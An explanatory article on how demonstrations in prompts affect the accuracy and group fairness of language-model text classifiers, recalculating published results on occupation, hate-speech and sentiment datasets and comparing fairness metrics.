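# Zero-shot and few-shot prompting and the fairness of language model classifiers

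## What are zero-shot and few-shot classifiers, and how is their fairness measured?

Text classification means giving a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam, toxic or harmless, or one of eight occupations. Building a classifier used to mean collecting thousands of labelled texts and training a model on them. A large language model, already trained on enormous amounts of writing to predict how a text continues, can classify text without those steps. The user describes the task in words, adds the text, and reads the label from the model's continuation.

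The terms "zero-shot" and "few-shot", as used here, come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and the item to classify. A few-shot prompt also contains some labelled examples, called demonstrations or shots, before the item. GPT-3 had room for 10 to 100 demonstrations, but classification studies more often use between 2 and 20. Neither kind of prompt changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so demonstrations affect only the model's response to the prompt that contains them. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that the zero-shot setting is sometimes "unfairly hard", because even a person may not know what form the answer should take without an example.

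Fairness matters because a classifier's mistakes may affect some people more than others. If a recruiter searches for physicians and the software has filed a physician under "teacher", the recruiter never sees that person. A single score for the whole dataset can hide that this happens to women more often than to men. Demonstrations change the model's answers, so they can also change whom it misclassifies.

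### One task, two prompts

Guessing an occupation from a short biography is a common test case. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, gathered biographies from the web for this purpose and cut off the opening sentence, which states the occupation. Aguirre, Sasse and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models*, later gave such biographies to language models in a very plain template. With an invented biography filled in, the zero-shot version looks like this:

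```
She completed her residency in Boston in 2004 and now treats
children with asthma at a clinic in Denver.
Occupations: attorney, dentist, journalist, photographer,
physician, professor, psychologist, teacher
The occupation of this person is
```

There is hardly an instruction here in the ordinary sense. The list of options and the unfinished sentence do that work. The few-shot version puts solved cases in front, each in the same template:

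```
He covers city politics for a daily newspaper and has won two
awards for his reporting.
Occupations: attorney, dentist, journalist, photographer,
physician, professor, psychologist, teacher
The occupation of this person is journalist

She prepares pupils for their algebra exams and coaches the
school chess team.
Occupations: attorney, dentist, journalist, photographer,
physician, professor, psychologist, teacher
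The occupation of this person is teacher

She completed her residency in Boston in 2004 and now treats
children with asthma at a clinic in Denver.
Occupations: attorney, dentist, journalist, photographer,
physician, professor, psychologist, teacher
The occupation of this person is
```

The selection strategy is the rule for choosing the demonstrations. For example, they can be chosen at random from a pool of labelled data, by similarity to the item being classified, or so that they include equal numbers of men and women.

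How well an unfinished sentence works as a request depends on the model's training. A base model has learned only to predict text. For it, a prompt is the start of a document that might continue with "not stated" or "one that demands patience" as easily as with "physician". In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) further trained a base model with 137 billion weights on more than 60 existing datasets, rewritten as instructions with answers. They named this procedure instruction tuning, and models trained with it or its later variants are called instruction-tuned models. Chat assistants are one example. Some model families come in both forms, which allows a direct comparison. Aguirre and colleagues, for example, tested Llama 2 as a base model and as a chat model.

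The model produces text, or more exactly probabilities for pieces of text, and someone still has to turn these into a label. One way is to ignore everything the model might write except the permitted labels, and to take the likeliest of them:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} \; p(y \mid x, C)$$

Here $Y$ is the list of labels, $x$ the item, and $C$ everything else in the prompt, including any demonstrations. This method always yields a valid answer, but longer labels have more tokens and tend to get a lower total probability, so Brown and colleagues compared the likelihood per token on most tasks. Wei and colleagues point out that if there are many ways of saying "yes", the probability is divided among them, and the word "yes" may score lower than "no" for that reason alone. They therefore listed the options in the prompt, as the template above does.

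The other way is to let the model write and then search the output for a label. Aguirre and colleagues allowed up to five tokens (the word pieces a model reads and writes) and accepted "lawyer" for "attorney". This method works with any model that returns text, but it can score an answer as wrong because its wording is unexpected. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) count any answer outside the label set as an error, and warn that a program that checks only the first token will misread a correct "toxic" written as "to" plus "xic". A low score can therefore mean that the model cannot distinguish physicians from teachers, or only that it used unexpected words.

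### Accuracy and the level of chance

The measures of accuracy and the measures of fairness share one ingredient, recall. Of all the biographies that really belong to physicians, recall is the share that the classifier labels "physician". Precision starts from the other end: of all the biographies labelled "physician", it is the share that really belong to physicians. For a class $y$,

$$R_y = \frac{\text{correct}_y}{\text{actual}_y}, \qquad P_y = \frac{\text{correct}_y}{\text{predicted}_y}$$

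The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low whenever either of them is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores over all $n$ classes, so that a rare occupation counts as much as a common one:

$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{y} \frac{2 P_y R_y}{P_y + R_y} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{y} \frac{\text{correct}_y}{\text{predicted}_y + \text{actual}_y}$$

Some papers use "macro-F1" to mean the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, rather than the average of the per-class F1 scores. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, showed that the two can differ by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so macro-F1 scores from different papers are not always comparable.

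Such scores are hard to interpret without a chance baseline, the score that guessing would earn on the same data. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, define the standard baseline as the expected accuracy of picking labels uniformly at random, which is 12.5% for eight equally common occupations. They also explain that this baseline is too low when a researcher tries many prompts on one small test set and keeps the best, because the best score may be partly luck. On 100 yes/no items, the expected accuracy of one random guesser is 50%, but that of the best of ten is about 58%, which is the fairer baseline for the best of ten prompts.

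The chance level for macro-F1 depends on how one guesses. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that random guessing over $n$ classes can reach at most $1/n$, and only when the guesses follow the true class frequencies. A classifier that always gives the same label does much worse. With eight balanced classes, it has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/8 on one class, for an F1 of 2/9, and scores zero on the other seven, so its macro-F1 is about 2.8%. With two balanced classes, its macro-F1 is 33%, while its accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss would get.

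### Fairness between groups

Group fairness means that some rate is equal across demographic groups, and the definitions differ in which rate they choose. De-Arteaga and colleagues chose recall. For each occupation they subtract one gender's recall from the other's, which gives a signed gap per occupation. Aguirre and colleagues turn this into a score that also works for more than two groups, by taking the largest difference between any two of them:

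$$\text{1-GAP} = 1 - \max_{g,h}\,\bigl|R_{g,y} - R_{h,y}\bigr|$$

A value of 1, or 100 on a percentage scale, means equal recall. The formula does not specify which occupation $y$ refers to when there are eight, but the score most likely reports the one with the widest gap. The published scores on the biographies are all multiples of 0.2 percentage points, which is the smallest possible change in recall within a single occupation, because the test set has 500 biographies for each gender in each occupation. This standard is strict and slightly noisy. A classifier with a true recall of 80% for both genders in all eight occupations would still show a widest gap of four or five points by chance, and would score about 95 or 96.

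Demographic parity compares how often each group receives the positive label, whatever the truth:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$$

$A$ is the protected attribute, such as gender, and $\hat{Y}=1$ is the positive prediction. Studies rarely require the two rates to be exactly equal. In *Few-Shot Fairness*, Chhikara, Vedula and colleagues (2024) count a batch of decisions as fair if the rates are within 0.2 of each other.

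Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that demographic parity can forbid a perfect classifier. If two groups really do repay loans at different rates, a bank that predicts every repayment correctly will approve them at different rates. Parity also permits a bank to approve qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as the percentages match. Their alternative, equalized odds, compares like with like:

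$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

For $y=1$, this means equal recall (the true positive rate). For $y=0$, it means an equal false positive rate, the share of actual negatives wrongly labeled positive. Equal recall alone is called equal opportunity, which 1-GAP measures.

Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, require that similar people receive similar treatment. If $M(x)$ is the distribution of outcomes for person $x$, $d$ measures how much two people differ in ways relevant to the task, and $D$ measures how much their outcomes differ, then

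$$D(M(x), M(x')) \le d(x, x')$$

It is hard to agree on $d$. Work on language models mostly avoids the problem by comparing only records that differ in nothing but the protected attribute. The distance between two such records is taken to be zero, so they must receive the same decision. A common test changes "she" to "he" in a biography and checks whether the label changes. This is easy to run, but a biography that mentions a women's college still signals gender after the pronoun has changed. Counterfactual fairness, which the survey *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (2021) lists as a separate notion, uses a causal model to estimate what the whole record would have been if the person had belonged to the other group. A pronoun swap does not do this, because it leaves the rest of the record unchanged.

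The group criteria can contradict one another on the same data. Suppose that a hospital's recruiting software labels 200 biographies as "physician" or "other". Of the 100 men, 60 are physicians; of the 100 women, 30 are. Two classifiers, with invented counts, produce these results:

| Classifier | Group | Physicians labelled "physician" | Others labelled "physician" | Share labelled "physician" | Recall | False positive rate |
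|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Men | 54 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 58% | 90% | 10% |
| A | Women | 27 of 30 | 7 of 70 | 34% | 90% | 10% |
| B | Men | 42 of 60 | 3 of 40 | 45% | 70% | 7.5% |
| B | Women | 27 of 30 | 18 of 70 | 45% | 90% | 26% |

Classifier A satisfies equalized odds, and its 1-GAP for physicians is 100, but it fails demographic parity by 24 points. Classifier B meets demographic parity exactly, and its 1-GAP is 80. It does so by overlooking 18 male physicians and adding 18 women who are not physicians, which is the behaviour that Hardt and colleagues criticise. Classifier B is also less accurate than Classifier A, at 79% compared with 90%.

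The 24 points are no accident of the numbers. If $\pi_g$ is the share of true physicians in group $g$, and both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), the difference in positive labels is

$$(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) \times (\pi_{\text{men}} - \pi_{\text{women}}) = (0.9 - 0.1) \times (0.6 - 0.3) = 0.24$$

When the groups really differ, this is zero only if the true positive rate equals the false positive rate, meaning that the classifier is as likely to write "physician" for a teacher as for a physician. The classifier can therefore meet both criteria only if its output carries no information about the label.

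### The classifier that always gives the same answer

The simplest classifier of this kind, which labels every biography "physician", is perfectly fair by every definition above but useless. Its recall, false positive rate and share of positive labels are all 100% for both men and women, and changing a pronoun never changes its answer. Hardt and colleagues mention the constant predictor as a trivial way of satisfying equalized odds, and Dwork and colleagues note that treating everyone identically always meets their condition. The same problem occurs with eight occupations. A classifier that always answers "professor" has a recall of 100% for professors and zero for every other occupation, regardless of gender, so all eight gaps are zero and 1-GAP is 100. A model whose output never matches any label gets the same score, because its recall is zero for everyone.

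Language models can give the same label whatever the input, a failure Guo and Yuan call label collapse. Accuracy is a poor way to detect it, because a collapsed model still gets about half the answers right on a balanced two-label task. Macro-F1 shows the collapse more clearly, provided one knows what a constant answer would score on the same data.

A milder form of the problem remains when a classifier has not fully collapsed, because the gap between two recalls can never exceed the larger of them. If a classifier finds 4% of male dentists and 1% of female dentists, men are four times as likely to get the right label, but 1-GAP for dentists is 97. A classifier that finds 90% of the men and 80% of the women treats the two groups far more alike in proportion but scores only 90. Low recall therefore produces high fairness scores, and a prompt change that raises a failing classifier's recall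 is liable to lower its fairness score by making room for a gap. Aguirre and colleagues disregard the fairness of any model whose macro-F1 falls below that of a random classifier. This removes the worst cases, but just above the threshold the room for a gap is often still small, so a fairness score should be reported with the classifier's accuracy and the chance baseline.

### Evenness across labels is something else

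A reader who searches this literature for "fairness" will soon come across Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-guided Few-shot Prompting for Large Language Models*, who mean something different by the word. Their concern is whether a prompt tilts the model towards some answers before it has seen any content. They replace the item with a meaningless string such as "[N/A]", record the probability of each label, and compute the entropy of the result:

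$$\text{fair}(\rho) = -\sum_{y \in Y} p(y \mid \rho \oplus \eta)\,\log p(y \mid \rho \oplus \eta)$$

Here $\rho$ is the prompt with its demonstrations, $\eta$ is the meaningless item, and $\oplus$ means that one follows the other. With eight occupations, the score peaks at $\log 8 \approx 2.08$, when all are equally likely. If the prompt alone gives "physician" a probability of 93% and every other label 1%, the score drops to about 0.39. The formula does not include demographic groups, and Ma and colleagues distinguish their notion from social bias in a footnote. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of probing a prompt with a meaningless item, and used it to correct a model's probabilities.

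The clearer name for such a tilt is label bias, which Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, define as an undesirable preference for certain answers over others. One of their measures works on the finished predictions. It takes the accuracy within each class, $\text{acc}_i$, and divides its spread by the overall accuracy:

$$\text{RSD} = \frac{1}{\text{acc}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\text{acc}_i - \text{acc})^2}$$

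RSD, the relative standard deviation, compares how well a classifier recognises different occupations, such as physicians and teachers, while 1-GAP compares how well it recognises men and women within the same occupation. The two measures can disagree. A classifier that always answers "professor" has a perfect 1-GAP, but over eight balanced classes its RSD is about 2.65, the worst value that a constant answer can produce there. A classifier that recognises 90% of the men and 70% of the women in every occupation, with equal numbers of each, has an RSD of zero because it does equally well on every occupation, but its 1-GAP is 80 because of the 20-point difference between men and women.

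## Is zero-shot prompting fairer when language models classify text?

Zero-shot prompting is fairer on the published averages, but much of its advantage comes from models that could hardly do the task. In the largest direct comparison, Aguirre and colleagues ran the same models on the same texts with and without demonstrations. They published every model's score, so readers can recompute the averages without the models that failed. Without them, the advantage disappears for classifying occupations and remains for detecting hate speech, although the hate speech result is based on few models and a noisy measure. For sentiment, there was none to begin with, and excluding the failed models doesn't change that.

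### Twelve models and three datasets

The twelve models belong to the generation between GPT-3 in 2020 and Llama 2 in 2023. Five are base models: LLaMA with 13 and 65 billion weights, Llama 2 with 13 and 70 billion, and UL2 with 20 billion. The other seven are instruction-tuned: the two chat versions of Llama 2, Alpaca with 7 and 13 billion weights, Flan-UL2, and OpenAI's davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo. Far stronger models have since replaced all of them, so the study is out of date as a guide to particular models. Its design is still useful because few later studies compare zero-shot and few-shot prompts on text and report fairness for both.

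For the biographies, Aguirre and colleagues kept the eight occupations with at least 1,000 men and 1,000 women in the test data, and drew 500 men and 500 women from each, for a total of 8,000 biographies. In Twitter Sentiment, the task is to classify tweets as happy or sad. The groups are two dialects, African-American English and Standard American English, which stand in for race. The test set has 2,000 tweets for each combination of dialect and sentiment, also 8,000 in all. HateXplain contains posts from Twitter and the social network Gab, and the task is to decide whether a post contains offensive language. The original labels are "hate speech", "offensive" and "normal", and Aguirre and colleagues merged the first two into "toxic". The groups are the races that the posts are about, so a gap on HateXplain concerns the people being discussed, whereas a gap on Twitter Sentiment concerns people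 who write in a certain dialect.

Each model classified each text with no demonstrations and with ten. The team also tried five at first, but dropped that setting after finding no meaningful difference. The simplest few-shot condition used ten demonstrations chosen at random from the training data. This is the condition to compare with zero-shot prompting, since the four other selection strategies raise separate questions. The models generated text at temperature 1.0, drawing each token at random according to its probability. The team tested other temperatures only on Flan-UL2 and found that they made little difference.

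Besides measuring 1-GAP, the team used a significance test to decide whether a classifier was fair. They bootstrapped the test data, resampling it 100 times and computing each group's recall each time, then used a Kruskal-Wallis test to check whether the groups' recalls came from one distribution. This method finds unfairness too readily because it treats 100 resamplings of the same texts as 100 independent observations. If a classifier finds 80% of the male dentists and 79% of the female ones, with 500 of each, the ordinary standard error of that gap is about 2.5 points, so the one-point gap could easily be due to chance. Across 100 resamplings, however, the standard error of the difference in means is only about 0.25 points, and the same gap looks highly significant. The test also compares groups under a single prompt rather than comparing the zero-shot prompt with the few-shot prompt.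 For that comparison, the published table gives scores but no margins of error.

### What the averages show

Averaged over all twelve models, 1-GAP was higher without demonstrations on two of the three datasets. It was 86.6 with zero-shot prompts and 78.9 with random demonstrations on HateXplain, and 94.8 and 88.2 respectively on the biographies. On the tweets, it was slightly lower with zero-shot prompts, at 96.6 compared with 97.1. Aguirre and colleagues report that random demonstrations improved performance in about 70% of individual comparisons and worsened fairness in about 60%. A count from their table gives 23 of 36 comparisons (64%) for each, with one tie in each count.

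These averages include the below-chance classifiers whose fairness the team had decided to disregard. On the biographies this matters a great deal. Five models had a zero-shot macro-F1 below 12 together with a 1-GAP above 99:

| Model | Zero-shot macro-F1 | Zero-shot 1-GAP | Macro-F1 with random demonstrations | 1-GAP with random demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | 11.5 | 99.8 | 74.2 | 82.0 |
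| LLaMA 65B | 8.0 | 99.4 | 73.7 | 86.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.3 | 99.8 | 76.7 | 78.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.1 | 100.0 | 76.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.2 | 99.6 | 63.4 | 91.0 |

Four of the five are base models. Llama 2 13B's macro-F1 of 2.1 is below the 2.8 it would have scored by giving the same answer every time, so it probably wrote something outside the list of occupations for most biographies, which left its recall close to zero for both men and women. With demonstrations it began to classify, and its recall could differ between the two groups. These five models lost a total of 78.0 points of 1-GAP, and all twelve lost 78.6. Almost all of the zero-shot advantage on this dataset therefore comes from models that could not do the task without demonstrations.

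### The same scores without the failed classifiers

A better comparison includes only the models that beat chance under both prompts. The right-hand columns below are recalculated from the published scores, and Aguirre and colleagues do not report these results themselves.

| Dataset | All 12 models, zero-shot | All 12 models, random demonstrations | Models above chance in both | Those models, zero-shot | Those models, random demonstrations |
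|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | 94.8 | 88.2 | 5 | 88.6 | 87.8 |
| HateXplain | 86.6 | 78.9 | 5 | 86.8 | 75.5 |
| Twitter Sentiment | 96.6 | 97.1 | 3 | 96.4 | 96.8 |

The zero-shot advantage on the biographies shrinks from 6.6 points to 0.8. On HateXplain it grows from 7.7 to 11.3, and on the tweets it stays slightly negative. The models behind these means are these:

| Model | Bias in Bios, 1-GAP | HateXplain, 1-GAP | Twitter Sentiment, 1-GAP |
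|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-003 | 79.2 → 77.8 | 84.7 → 74.0 | 97.5 → 93.9 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 87.4 → 88.8 | 85.6 → 80.5 | below chance |
| Flan-UL2 | 92.8 → 84.6 | 71.0 → 83.8 | 99.6 → 99.1 |
| Llama 2 13B-chat | 98.4 → 93.2 | 93.5 → 71.1 | 92.1 → 97.3 |
| Llama 2 70B-chat | 85.4 → 94.6 | 99.1 → 68.2 | below chance |

(Each cell gives the zero-shot score, then the score with random demonstrations.)

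All five models are instruction-tuned, so the recalculation doesn't cover base models, which mostly failed without demonstrations. But instruction-tuned models are the ones people now use as zero-shot classifiers. Demonstrations lowered 1-GAP in 9 of the 13 comparisons. If they were equally likely to raise or lower it, 9 or more decreases would occur by chance about one time in seven, and the 13 comparisons are not independent, since the same few models recur.

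The averages are no more reliable. If we treat the models as a sample, the mean change is a loss of 0.8 points on the biographies, with a standard error of about 3, and a gain of 0.4 points on the tweets, with a standard error of 2.6. The mean loss on HateXplain is larger, at 11.3 points, but its standard error is 7.5 because the individual changes range from a loss of 31 points to a gain of 13.

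The main results table misprints the random classifier's macro-F1 on the biographies as 45.2, the figure for HateXplain. The correct value for eight equally common occupations is 12.5, which Aguirre and colleagues give in the appendix of both the 2023 preprint and the final version. At the correct threshold, a sixth model qualifies, Alpaca 13B, with a macro-F1 of 29.0 without demonstrations and 18.2 with them. The two means become 89.9 and 89.7, which reduces the zero-shot advantage to 0.2 points. However, Alpaca 13B is weak evidence about fairness, because its 1-GAP scores of 96.0 and 99.2 mostly reflect how few biographies it classified correctly.

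The appendices also differ from the main table on HateXplain, giving chance as 61.3 instead of 45.2. Here the main table seems to be right, because no method of guessing between two labels has an expected macro-F1 above 50. If roughly 80% of the test posts are toxic, a coin toss has a macro-F1 of about 45 and an F1 of about 61.5 on the toxic class alone, so 61.3 is probably the score for that class. The same assumption explains UL2's odd results. A classifier that calls every post toxic would have a macro-F1 of 44.4. UL2 scored 44.3 or 44.4 with every kind of demonstration, with a 1-GAP between 96.7 and 100, so it very likely gave nearly every post the same label.

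### Failure does not always look fair

On HateXplain, unlike on the biographies, poor zero-shot classifiers did not get higher fairness scores. The five models that fell below chance without demonstrations had a mean 1-GAP of 84.4, slightly less than the 86.8 of the five that passed in both settings. With only two possible answers, a poor classifier still gets many posts right by chance, and it can do so more often for one group than for another. The failed models therefore did not inflate the zero-shot average, but removing the failures also removes the collapsed UL2, which had raised the few-shot average.

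The way of reading off the answer matters too. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) gave 30,000 biographies and a list of 28 occupations to 16 open instruction-tuned models, the largest with 9 billion weights. The prompts had no demonstrations, and the models could output nothing except an occupation from the list. The measure of unfairness was the total variation distance between the occupations predicted for men and for women:

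$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y}\bigl|\Pr(\hat{Y}=y \mid \text{man}) - \Pr(\hat{Y}=y \mid \text{woman})\bigr|$$

This is the share of one gender's predictions that would have to change for the two distributions to match. Like demographic parity, it counts real differences between men's and women's jobs as a gap. The smallest model, SmolLM2-360M, was right 13.9% of the time, while always answering "professor" would have been right 30.0% of the time. It still had a gap of 24.3%. A larger model from the same family, with 1.7 billion weights, had an accuracy of 28.7% and a gap of 13.3%. The failed models in the older study looked nearly perfectly fair because of unmatched answers and a recall-based score. If they had been forced to pick an occupation and had been scored on parity, they could have looked very unfair while being just as incompetent.

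### How far to trust the HateXplain gap

The 11-point advantage is large, but it depends heavily on one model. With zero-shot prompts on HateXplain, Llama 2 70B-chat had a macro-F1 of 48.5, barely above the 45.2 of a random classifier, and a 1-GAP of 99.1. Weak classifiers often score well on fairness because they do little to distinguish between texts. Without Llama 2 70B-chat, the other four models average 83.7 with zero-shot prompts and 77.4 with random demonstrations, an advantage of 6.4 points when calculated from the unrounded means.

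The measure is also shaky on this dataset. The biographies have two large groups, but HateXplain has several racial groups, some of them small. A later study, *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026), sampled 500 of HateXplain's 1,924 test posts. The sample contained nine posts about white people that were not hate speech, and four such posts about Arabs. At the same rates, the full test set would have around 35 and 15. The older study merged "offensive" with "hate speech", which leaves even fewer posts that count as normal. With 15 posts in a group, one post changes recall by almost 7 points.

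The 1-GAP of Llama 2 13B-chat on HateXplain ranged from 49.2 to 93.3 across the five ways of choosing ten demonstrations, while its macro-F1 stayed between 58.9 and 63.0. Differences in 1-GAP that large cannot all reflect how much a strategy helps or harms. The direction of the HateXplain result may well be right, since four of the five models moved the same way, but the 11-point drop should not be taken as an estimate of how much demonstrations reduce fairness in general.

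### Small recall gaps on the tweets

The models showed hardly any unfairness on Twitter Sentiment, so demonstrations had little to change. Every 1-GAP in the two main conditions was above 91, including for the accurate models. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the models may be overfitted to a task that appears often in benchmarks. But the models' best macro-F1 was only 71.1, which is lower than one would expect if they had memorised the answers.

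A model with equal recall may still label a post differently depending on its dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six newer models the same posts in African-American and Standard American English. Because rewriting a post can change its meaning, the study also translated the Standard American English versions back into African-American English, and kept only the posts whose original and back-translation received the same label. The predicted sentiment changed with the dialect for 13% to 48% of these posts, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-R1 changed their label on more than a third.

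Both findings can be true. Suppose a model reads 100 happy posts in both dialects and changes its label on 20 of them, ten from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right. Its recall is the same in both dialects, so 1-GAP is 100, even though one author in five would get a different label for writing in the other dialect. The older study could not detect such changes because it compared different tweets by different people, not rewritten pairs. Zero-shot and few-shot prompts tie on group fairness here, but nobody has shown that they also tie on individual fairness.

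### Compared with a fine-tuned classifier

The alternative to prompting is to fine-tune a small model on labelled data. Aguirre and colleagues did this with descendants of BERT, an older kind of language model that suits classification. They used RoBERTa for the biographies and BERTweet for the two social-media datasets. The training sets were large, with 183,638 biographies and 160,000 tweets. The researchers admit that picking ten demonstrations from so many examples is a little artificial: "If we indeed have hundreds or thousands of examples, train a model!"

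They trained each classifier twice, once for accuracy alone and once with a penalty for unequal recall. The penalty uses a number $\epsilon$, the smallest value for which the recalls of any two groups $g$ and $h$ satisfy

$$e^{-\epsilon} \le \frac{R_g}{R_h} \le e^{\epsilon}$$

Equal recalls give $\epsilon = 0$. Training then minimises the average prediction loss plus $\lambda \max(0, \epsilon - \epsilon_t)$, where $\epsilon_t$ is the tolerated inequality, here zero, and $\lambda$ weights fairness against accuracy. Because the penalty depends on the ratio of the recalls, not their difference, it can still be large when recall is low for everybody. Recalls of 90% and 80% give an $\epsilon$ of 0.12, while recalls of 4% and 1% give 1.39.

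The next table compares these classifiers with the prompted models that beat chance in both settings. Each cell gives macro-F1 followed by 1-GAP, and the means for the prompted models are again recalculated.

| Dataset | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with fairness penalty | Zero-shot prompts | Random demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | 79.6 / 91.2 | 77.5 / 92.0 | 77.7 / 88.6 | 81.5 / 87.8 |
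| HateXplain | 72.7 / 40.0 | 73.2 / 86.9 | 59.6 / 86.8 | 63.9 / 75.5 |
| Twitter Sentiment | 76.6 / 83.9 | 76.5 / 88.7 | 64.2 / 96.4 | 66.6 / 96.8 |

According to the paper's summary, prompted models tend to be fairer than fine-tuned ones but much less accurate. This holds for the two social-media datasets but not for the biographies, where the prompted models were about as accurate as RoBERTa and slightly less fair. On HateXplain, the ordinary fine-tuned classifier was by far the least fair, with a gap of 60 points between two racial groups, and the penalty removed most of that gap without reducing accuracy. Zero-shot prompts matched the penalised classifier on fairness, but their macro-F1 was almost 14 points lower. Anyone with enough labelled posts and group labels for training would have had little reason to choose either kind of prompt for that task.

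### Replications with newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the whole design on current models. The closest later comparison is in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* by Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), who mainly studied whether explanations of a model's predictions can expose bias. They also prompted Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion weights, with and without demonstrations, to label comments from the Civil Comments dataset as toxic or not. The comments mentioned a race (black or white), a gender, or a religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). The researchers left out comments with slurs and took equal numbers from each group.

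For each error rate they add up how far every group lies from the average of the groups. With two groups this equals the plain difference between them. They also measure individual unfairness, by replacing the words that name a group with words for another group and recording how much the probability of the predicted label changes. Lower is better for everything except accuracy:

| Measure (zero-shot → few-shot) | Race | Gender | Religion |
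|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.55 → 70.15 | 79.75 → 80.73 | 77.50 → 79.53 |
| Disparity in accuracy | 0.60 → 1.80 | 0.00 → 0.65 | 17.40 → 18.93 |
| Disparity in false positive rate | 7.13 → 10.02 | 1.40 → 2.50 | 21.07 → 19.31 |
| Disparity in false negative rate | 13.25 → 11.89 | 3.71 → 9.15 | 5.17 → 5.57 |
| Individual unfairness | 2.55 → 3.18 | 2.41 → 3.34 | 3.32 → 3.76 |

Demonstrations slightly improved accuracy for all three attributes but made ten of the twelve fairness figures worse, even though Wang and colleagues had included few-shot prompting among their methods for reducing bias.

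Most of the changes are small. With 2,000 comments per group and an accuracy near 70%, a difference in accuracy between two groups has a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is more than the change for race or for gender. The ten figures are also not independent, because accuracy, false positives and false negatives come from the same predictions. The rise in individual unfairness, which occurred for race, gender and religion, is harder to dismiss. This measure compares each comment with altered copies of itself, so differences between the comments about one group and those about another cannot cause the rise. The result comes from one small model, though it agrees with HateXplain in both task and direction. Wang and colleagues report similar findings for other models and a second dataset, but they conclude that no method reduces every kind of bias, which is a weaker claim than that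 demonstrations do harm.

Their fine-tuned BERT classifier complicates the earlier comparison with trained models. It was 8 to 9 points more accurate than zero-shot Qwen3-4B, and its false positive rates were much more even across groups, with a disparity of 0.50 for race compared with Qwen's 7.13. But its false negative rates were less even for gender (11.98 compared with 3.71) and religion (30.9 compared with 5.17). Whether prompting or fine-tuning is fairer therefore depends on whether flagging harmless comments about a group is worse than missing abuse of it.

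Other recent work has tested newer models only with zero-shot prompts, so it cannot show which kind of prompt is fairer. It does show that leaving out demonstrations does not make a classifier neutral. In zero-shot tests on the biographies, *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) found higher recall when the gender suggested by a first name matched the stereotype of the occupation. The prompts had no examples from which the model could learn that association, so it must come from training.

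Averages can also hide such patterns in newer models. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), Llama 3.1 without bias correction classified 72.4% of biographies correctly. The overall gap in recall between men and women was 6.1 points, but the root mean square of the gaps within single occupations was 28.5 points. Large gaps favour men in some occupations and women in others, so they nearly cancel in the overall gap but not in the root mean square. Part of the 28.5 points may be noise, since the test used a reduced version of the dataset and rare occupations may have had few people of one gender.

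Zero-shot classifiers still make many errors on hate speech, and their error rates differ between groups. Badhe and Tiwari gave three recent models a written content policy and asked them to sort HateXplain posts into hateful, offensive and normal. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrongly labeled 41% of the non-hateful posts about protected groups as hate speech, Gemma 4 26B labeled 49%, and GLM-5.2 labeled 55%. Gemini's rate was 61% for the 23 such posts about Africans and 14% for the 29 about women.

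They then used 480 labelled posts to produce rules rather than as demonstrations. A second model turned the first one's errors into about ten written rules, which went into the prompt. Gemini's overall false alarm rate fell from 41% to 17%, and its macro-F1 rose from 58.9 to 68.4. The false alarm rate fell to 35% for posts about Africans and to zero for posts about women, but the gap between the two groups only narrowed from 47 points to 35. On a second dataset, the same method raised accuracy but also raised the rate of false alarms about protected groups from 7% to 19%, although with only 27 such posts, this was an increase from two mistakes to five.

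Some of these group differences come more from the test posts than from the models. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) found that a GLM model wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When the wording was the same and only the group differed, the excess shrank to 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Differences in missed hate speech remained under the same control. A benchmark with harder posts about one group will therefore make any prompt look more unfair on false alarms than it is. Harder posts alone cannot explain why the gap on HateXplain widened when the older models received demonstrations, because the models classified the same posts under both prompts.

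## Why do weak models gain accuracy from examples while strong models sometimes lose it?

How well a model does a particular task without examples seems to matter more than how strong it is in general. On the biographies, ten random demonstrations raised the macro-F1 of Alpaca 7B, one of the weakest models that Aguirre and colleagues tested, from 2.3 to 76.7, and lowered that of davinci-003, one of the strongest, from 82.8 to 80.0. But davinci-003 gained on HateXplain, from 64.1 to 70.0, and Alpaca 7B fell on the tweets from 35.9, which was already below chance, to 2.2.

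The full set of scores shows how mixed the picture is:

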